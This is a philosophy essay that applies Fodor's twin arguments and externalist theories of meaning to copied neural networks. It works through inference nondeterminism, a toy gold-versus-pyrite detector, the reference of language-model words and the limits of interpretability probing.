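Atom-for-atom copies of people exist only in thought experiments, but people copy artificial neural networks every day. A trained network consists mostly of numbers called weights, which determine how strongly its simple processing units affect one another. A company can store the weights in a file and use it to run the network on many computers at once, for unrelated users. Fodor's argument about twins applies only to duplicates, and two networks can have the same weights without being duplicates. The argument therefore doesn't show that all these copies share every property that explains what they do.

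### What the weights leave open

Together with the arrangement of a network's units, the weights determine a mathematical function from inputs to outputs. A language model's input is a text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its output is a probability for each token that might come next. The weights alone don't determine what a running copy does on a particular occasion. That also depends on four other things:

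- the activations, which are the temporary values of the units while the network processes an input
- the stored context, such as the conversation so far
- the sampling procedure, which picks one token from the probabilities
- any tools that the operator has attached, such as a search engine

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) suggests that a network would encode lasting beliefs in its weights and active judgments in its activations. A lasting belief is one that a person holds even when asleep, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France. Two copies of a network in the middle of different conversations might therefore share their lasting beliefs but not their current thoughts. Because their activations differ, they are not twins in Fodor's sense, just as Oscar asleep and his twin awake would not be.

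Operators can remove the randomness of sampling by setting a model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it always choose the most probable token, but the same question often still gets different answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes an experiment in which a large model, Qwen3-235B, received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date, May 11, 1918. They first differed at his birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

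The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but if it starts with 10²⁰, subtracts 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher, and everything the model writes afterwards may then differ. After the lab replaced the relevant routines with ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers matched.

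Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much this matters for accuracy. They ran four models at temperature zero under 12 settings, combining two chip types, two chip counts and three batch sizes. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the settings, or nearly three problems. With a 32-bit format, the standard deviation was zero. On another set of mathematics problems, over 90% of the model's answers diverged at some point in the 16-bit format, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit one. In one example, the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75% and 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%.

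These results don't refute individualism, but they show that identical weights don't guarantee identical behaviour. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a server given exactly the same set of requests returns the same outputs. A stranger's request changes someone else's answer by changing the order of additions inside the chip, which is the kind of physical route Fodor required. Yuan and colleagues explain the order slightly differently, by how the chip schedules its parallel work. The lab considers this incomplete, since the computation that produces a model's answers doesn't normally depend on which part of the chip finishes first. If some of the variation did come from chance, Fodor could compare the probabilities of the outputs instead.

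Operators can remove most of this variation if they accept a slower service. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for its implementation. Copies on different machines can still differ, because different chips, drivers and software versions can also change the arithmetic (*Stochastic CHAOS*, 2026).

It is also unclear where a network ends. Fodor's twins are alike from the skin inwards, but a network has no comparable boundary. Two copies that use different search engines may be duplicates if we count the search engine as part of their surroundings, but not if we count it as part of the network. The same choice arises for the other requests in a batch. Either choice works if we keep to it throughout an argument. From here on, two networks count as duplicates only if they run the same program on the same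 kind of hardware, with the same weights, activations, stored context and random numbers. Everything else, including tools and other requests, belongs to their surroundings.

### Copying a file and repeating a training run

Duplicate networks can arise when someone trains a network once and runs copies of it in two places, or when two groups train networks separately and end up with the same weights.

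The copies have the same history up to the moment of copying. If one stays in the environment where it was trained and the other is moved to a different one, the moved copy is more like Oscar after a flight to Twin Earth than like his twin, who never lived on Earth.

Two networks trained separately can have different histories from the start, as Oscar and his twin do. Suppose two groups in different environments each train a network, using the same initial weights, learning procedure and numerical data, but the numbers are measurements of a different substance in each environment. Training adjusts the weights by calculating with the numbers, so the two networks end up with identical weights even though they learned from samples of different substances.

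Two large models would almost never end up with identical weights by accident. Even two training runs on the same data can end up with different weights, because one common operation in training language models runs much faster if the chip adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, which can change the rounding. But we can completely describe a case with two small networks, which no one can do for Oscar's brain.

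### Gold and pyrite

A network has two sensors pointed at a rock. The first measures how yellow the rock is (x₁), and the second measures how shiny it is (x₂). The network computes the score 2x₁ + x₂ − 2 and outputs "G" if the score is greater than 0 and "other" if it isn't. A rock with readings (1, 1) scores 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, so the output is "G". A dull yellow rock with readings (1, 0) scores 0, so the output is "other".

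In environment A, of every 100 rocks with the reading (1, 1), 95 are gold and five are pyrite, or fool's gold. In environment B, 95 are pyrite and five are gold. Each environment has an assayer who tests the training samples chemically and labels them. The assayer in A writes "G" for gold, because the miners there want gold. The assayer in B writes "G" for pyrite, because a factory there uses its sulphur. For every 100 rocks with the reading (1, 1), each assayer therefore produces 95 rows labelled "G" and five labelled "other". If the rocks with other readings also give matching rows, and the rows come in the same order, the two data sets are identical.

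Let us say, as Putnam and Burge would, that "G" means gold for A's network and pyrite for B's. If we swap the networks and each network's "G" keeps its meaning, their answers to 100 rocks with the reading (1, 1) are as follows.

| | Correct answers in A | Correct answers in B |
|---|---|---|
| A's network, whose "G" means gold | 95 | 5 |
| B's network, whose "G" means pyrite | 5 | 95 |

In all four cases the network computes a score of 1 and answers "G" 100 times. Only the number of correct answers varies.

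This example avoids some of the problems with Twin Earth. Gold and pyrite both exist, so Fodor can't dismiss the case as contrary to the laws of nature, as he later dismissed XYZ. We also know exactly how the environment affected the networks. The minerals affected the weights only through the readings and labels, which were the same in A and B. Fodor's argument from mechanisms therefore works here if it works anywhere, since nothing about gold can have enabled A's network to produce outputs that B's network can't.

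The assayer in A labelled five of the shiny yellow rocks "other" during training because they were pyrite. This is a reason to count that network's "G" for pyrite as a mistake, and to doubt that "G" means "gold or pyrite" for both networks. That reading would fit their answers, since each gives "G" for both minerals, and it would make every answer in the table correct. Aydede argued for a similar reading of his tribesmen's symbol for water, but they never had a chemist to correct them, so this reason doesn't apply to them.

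### Applying Fodor's two tests

By the cross-context test, the networks have the same causal powers if we judge by scores and printed answers. When both are in A, each prints "G" for the same rocks. If a machine drops rocks into a bin whenever "G" appears, both networks fill the bin with 95 pieces of gold and five of pyrite. They would still match if they went on learning, because in the same place with the same assayer they would receive the same labels and change their weights in the same way.

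The verdict is different if we judge the answers by their meaning, because A's network would then classify a rock as gold in either environment and B's would classify it as pyrite. This problem led Fodor to add his 1991 condition, under which the difference between meaning gold and meaning pyrite does not count as a difference in causal powers, because its link to the difference in effects is conceptual. If a network means gold by "G" and answers "G", it has classified the rock as gold, whatever the facts about rocks or circuits.

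The numbers of correct answers are less straightforward. It is not a conceptual truth that a network whose "G" means gold is right 95 times in A, because A might have contained more pyrite. Being right 95 times therefore seems to meet Fodor's condition, much as Baker's winning answer did. But the proportion of gold in A only helps determine whether the network's answer is true, not what it prints when it receives the readings (1, 1). If we exclude links that depend on a conceptual truth plus facts that merely describe the effect further, we also exclude the link between meaning gold and being right 95 times.

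A wrong answer can have consequences. Suppose the mine in A installs B's network, and its manager knows from the manual that "G" means pyrite. She finds that the network is wrong 95 times out of 100 and sends it back. Her information about the networks explains what she does, even though the meaning of "G" seems to have caused the return. If someone had switched the manuals, she would have kept the network and returned an identical one from A. In the same way, Smith's records explained which drink he served on Burge's spaceship.

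### Where a copied file gets its meaning

Suppose now that only A trains a network, and someone takes a copy of the file to B. The two copies share a training history, so that history can't make them differ in meaning. Whether they differ depends on which facts fix what "G" means.

Chalmers contrasts two kinds of theory that differ on what a state represents. On teleological theories, this depends on what the state correlated with when the system evolved, or possibly when it learned. On informational theories, it depends more on what the state correlates with in its current environment. One could also say that "G" means whatever the network's current users mean by it.

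| What fixes the meaning of "G" | Copy in A | Copy in B | Correct answers in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training history | Gold | Gold | 5 of 100 |
| What "G" now goes with | Gold | Pyrite | 95 of 100 |
| Present users, if those in B use "G" for pyrite | Gold | Pyrite | 95 of 100 |
| Present users, if those in B rely on A's manual | Gold | Gold | 5 of 100 |

Training history seems the most natural answer when someone buys a gold detector in A and takes it to B. If its "G" lamp keeps lighting for pyrite, the buyer will complain that it doesn't work there. On the second theory, he would have to accept that the move had turned it into a good pyrite detector. That is too generous, because it means a detector can't be mostly wrong for long. But if a factory in B buys the file to look for pyrite, labels the lamp "pyrite" and is satisfied with the results, it would be pedantic to insist that the network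 is classifying all those rocks as gold.

Language models complicate this because they can learn during a conversation. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) discuss models that pick up a task from a few examples in the user's request. In one experiment, a model received colour words paired with numerical colour codes and then supplied codes for new words. Its weights stayed the same, and the learning disappeared when the exchange ended. They think such examples can still give a model a temporary function that concerns the world, and a standard of correctness.

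If so, users can turn copies of one model file into something close to twins. Suppose a user in environment A and a user in environment B each type ten pairs of readings and labels, and the two lists happen to match. The copies now have the same weights and activations, but one set of examples came from gold and the other from pyrite. Someone who thinks that a history of learning fixes meaning could say that "G" means different things in the two conversations, although the model's original training did not settle what "G" means.

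The copies print the same answer to the same readings, whichever row of the table is right. The theories disagree about when a copy is mistaken, but an individualist doesn't have to settle that dispute as long as mistakes and correct answers have the same causes.

### Which properties explain what a network does

Fodor's argument raises the question of whether duplicate networks share every property that explains their behaviour. Duplicates must share the first three candidate properties in this table, but they may differ in the other four.

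| Property | Must duplicates share it? | Would an individualist say that it explains behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| The function from inputs to outputs | Yes | Yes |
| The internal mechanism | Yes | Yes |
| The response to a given input | Yes, in the same surroundings | Yes, as part of the function |
| The inputs the network actually meets | No | Yes, but as circumstances and not as a way to classify its states |
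| What its states refer to, and whether its answers are true | No | No |
| Its training history | No | Only by explaining how it got its weights |
| Why the weights have the values they do | No | Only by explaining how it got its weights |

The function and the mechanism are different properties, even though duplicates share both. A network that computes 4x₁ + 2x₂ − 4 would give the same answer as the networks in A and B for every rock, but its score for the readings (1, 1) would be 2. Someone who saw only the answers couldn't tell the networks apart. To predict the effect of a fault that added 1.5 to the second sensor's contribution, or removed the first weight, an engineer would have to examine how the network computes its score.

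Of the properties the two networks don't share, their inputs are the easiest for an individualist to accept. If most rocks in A are shiny and yellow but most in B are dull, A's network will answer "G" more often, and we can't explain this without mentioning the rocks. But Crawford made the same point about a planet and its star. In both environments the rule is that the network answers "G" when the score exceeds 0, and the rocks are the circumstances we apply it to.

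Training history is a harder case. If a developer asks why a model keeps giving bad advice about some medicine, "because many of the documents in its training data were out of date" can be a good answer. An individualist will reply that those documents affect today's advice only through the weights they helped to produce. If an engineer had set the weights to 2, 1 and −2 by hand in a network that had not been trained on rocks, it would sort rocks the same way as the trained network. Similarly, a duplicate of a Hiroshima survivor would have the same risk of cancer without having been there.

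This reply is right about what produces the output, but nobody can predict how a large model will respond to a new question from its weights alone. Its training data is often the best evidence available. An individualist can accept this and still treat that history as evidence about the network's powers, much as a car's service record is evidence about its engine.

The last row differs from the one above it because explaining why the weights have certain values takes more than a list of what happened in training. The weight on yellowness is positive in A partly because gold is yellow, and in B partly because pyrite is yellow. If all the pyrite in the world had been blue, A's network would still have learned to answer "G" to yellow rocks, but B's wouldn't have. So the two networks have the same weights for different reasons. An individualist would say that these reasons explain how each network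 came to be the way it is, but that what it does now depends only on how it is.

The dispute is about reference and truth. We can explain why the mine in A gets so much gold from its sorting machine by the network's function and the proportion of gold among shiny yellow rocks. Neither depends on what "G" means, even though an explanation that mentions gold seems useful here. If a trickster had trained the network in A to mean pyrite by "G", the bin would contain the same 95 pieces of gold.

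Meaning is more useful for grouping networks that differ inside. Suppose a third network weighs each rock under water, estimates its density, and lights a lamp for gold. It shares only its purpose with the network in A, but a mine manager who knows that both are gold detectors can see why she might replace one with the other. Grouping them is like grouping Oscar with the Frenchman who asks for "eau". An individualist can accept that such groupings are useful for choosing equipment, but he has to explain why a science of networks should have no use for them.

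### The reference of a model's words

Philosophers who write about language models have mostly asked whether the models' words refer to anything, and seldom whether the answer matters to explaining what the models do. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply to the argument that a model can't refer to anything because it receives only strings of symbols. They describe a student named Luke whose only information about the mathematician Peano is the false claim that he proved arithmetic incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, who actually proved it. On their account, Luke's word refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. The strings that a model learns from have such histories too, and the model doesn't need to know those histories for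 its words to refer.

Suppose a company on Twin Earth, where the liquid called "water" is XYZ rather than H2O, trains a model on documents that match ours letter for letter. Its model ends up with the same weights as ours, and both print "Water is wet". If each model belongs to the speech community around it, "water" refers to H2O in our model's output and XYZ in the twin's, although the computations are the same.

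Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models belong to our speech community, and they leave open whether a model can have even the minimal intention to use a word as others do. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that such intentions are necessary even if externalism, the view that reference depends partly on things outside the speaker, is true. Luke may know next to nothing about Peano and still intend to refer to whoever the others are talking about. If a model can't intend even that, its words don't get their reference in the way Luke's do.

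In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald describe how a model's words could refer even if the model has no intentions. On their account, generated text can get its meaning from the meaningful text the model learned from, if the two are causally connected in the right way. They apply this even to very simple programs that choose each word based on the few words before it. The extreme case is a photocopier, whose copy of a letter about Peano is also about Peano.

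What a machine's output refers to may be a poor guide to the machine's internal states. If identical photocopiers on Earth and Twin Earth each copy a page about "water", the pages are about different liquids, but no engineer would classify the photocopiers differently. Likewise, a tourist can order tripe without having any thought of tripe. So an individualist can accept everything Mandelkern and Linzen say about words and still hold that the two models are in the same internal states.

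Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) also defends the view that models' words refer. They start from Saul Kripke's view that a name's history determines what it refers to, but they don't think there is only one way for words or states to get their content. As Mandelkern and Linzen report, they also think the standard externalist theories are too closely modelled on human beings. In a later paper, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), they consider adapting one such theory, on which a speaker's words mean whatever makes the best sense of how the speaker perceives and acts. For a system that does neither, the theory might be adapted to use its input and output data instead.

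This change would suit an individualist. The networks in A and B receive the same numbers and print the same letters, so a theory based only on these data would have to give both the same content. Another option in the same paper is that the standing conventions of English fix the meaning of a model's English sentences. That would distinguish a model on Earth from its duplicate on Twin Earth, but for a copied file we would have to decide whether to use the conventions of the people who wrote the training data or of the people who now read the output.

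### The content of internal states

Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim is harder for an individualist to dismiss because it concerns the model's internal states as well as its words. They ask how such states could be about things in the world independently of anyone's interpretation. They argue that sharing a structure with some part of the world isn't enough, because such matches are too easy to find. For example, a model's representations of colour words can be arranged much like the colours themselves. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) agrees that a mapping from internal states to things in the world doesn't show that a model represents those things.

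The networks in A and B have exactly the same internal structure, so if their states represent different minerals, something else must make the difference. This supports Coelho Mollo and Millière, who appeal to causal links with the world and a history of learning or selection. A language model's causal links to the world run through the people who wrote its training data, but Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think this disqualifies it from representing things, since most people have never been near enriched uranium and think about it through what others have said.

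As for history, they think the best source is a later stage of training in which people rank a model's answers, partly by how truthful they are, and developers adjust the weights to favour the kinds of answer that ranked highly. This gives the model the function of saying what is true, whereas predicting the next word concerns only text. The assayers in A and B do roughly the same job for the two small networks. If their corrections give "G" a function, it is to mark gold in A and pyrite in B. So on this account the networks' states, and not only their printed answers, differ in content.

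A network could also acquire a function after it is built. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the states of a system with the right internal organisation but no evolutionary history can acquire content once the system interacts with its surroundings, learns from feedback and settles into reliable patterns of success and failure. On this view, the network with the typed-in weights would begin without content and might come to represent gold after working in A for a while. It would print the same answers throughout if the feedback never changed the network.

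None of this gives the state behind "G" a new effect on the output, and Coelho Mollo and Millière don't say it does. They want to explain how a state can be correct or mistaken. An individualist could agree with them and still ask whether a science of networks needs states that differ in this respect.

The answer matters in practice to interpretability researchers, who try to explain in human terms what goes on inside a network. Chalmers thinks they should aim to find a system's "propositional attitudes", such as its beliefs and goals, or at least states that play a similar part in a system without a mind. He imagines a "thought log", a running list of what the system judges and is trying to do. He also sees that Twin Earth is a problem for this project, because if content depends on the environment, examining the network can't by itself settle what should go in the log.

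Probing, a popular method for finding out whether a network represents some fact, illustrates the problem. Researchers train a second, simpler program, called a probe, to read that fact off the network's activations. In an experiment that Chalmers discusses, Kenneth Li and colleagues did this with a model that had learned to play the board game Othello from lists of moves. Their probe predicted from the activations which squares held black or white pieces, and when they changed the activations to correspond to a different board, the model's moves changed to match. This is good evidence that the model uses information about the board. But suppose the lists had come from people who play with red and green pieces. The model would have been the same, and a probe trained on their boards would have read red and green pieces off the same activations, because the colours come from the researchers'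 labels.

Changing the activations doesn't remove the difficulty. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) asks whether a state's content depends on its relation to environmental inputs or to behavioural outputs. Experiments that alter a state and record the output provide evidence about the second relation, but they usually measure only the printed answer, which is the same for identical networks. Either small network prints "G" if we force its score above 0. We would have to track where the rock goes afterwards to learn that it goes to a smelter in A and a sulphur works in B.

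A similar caution applies to moving states from one model to another. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a state's "vehicle", the physical or computational thing that carries the content, from the content itself, and treats this distinction as limiting what a successful transfer can show. We could move the state behind "G" from A's network to B's without changing what B's network did next, but this would show only that the two states have the same vehicle.

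Chalmers offers three ways to deal with the environment. Researchers could interpret a system together with facts about its surroundings, although they may not know which facts matter. They could record only narrow content, which he thinks all mental states have and which may be enough for many purposes. Or they could use facts about the environment where they have them and a description such as "the clear liquid around here" where they don't.

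The third suggestion works well for gold and pyrite. The log entry "this rock is the kind of shiny yellow stuff we usually want" would fit both networks and give an engineer most of what he needed to predict their answers. It is less clear that the networks themselves have content of this sort, since they have two sensors and three fixed numbers, and nothing in them corresponds to "usually" or "want". Chalmers might say that the description is only a convenient stand-in. But the engineer could then predict the answers just as well from "2x₁ + x₂ is greater than 2", and Stich would ask why the log should mention content at all. Chalmers's proposal has a much better chance with a large language model, because the model has far more internal structure for a description to correspond to and no one can write down its function in a line.
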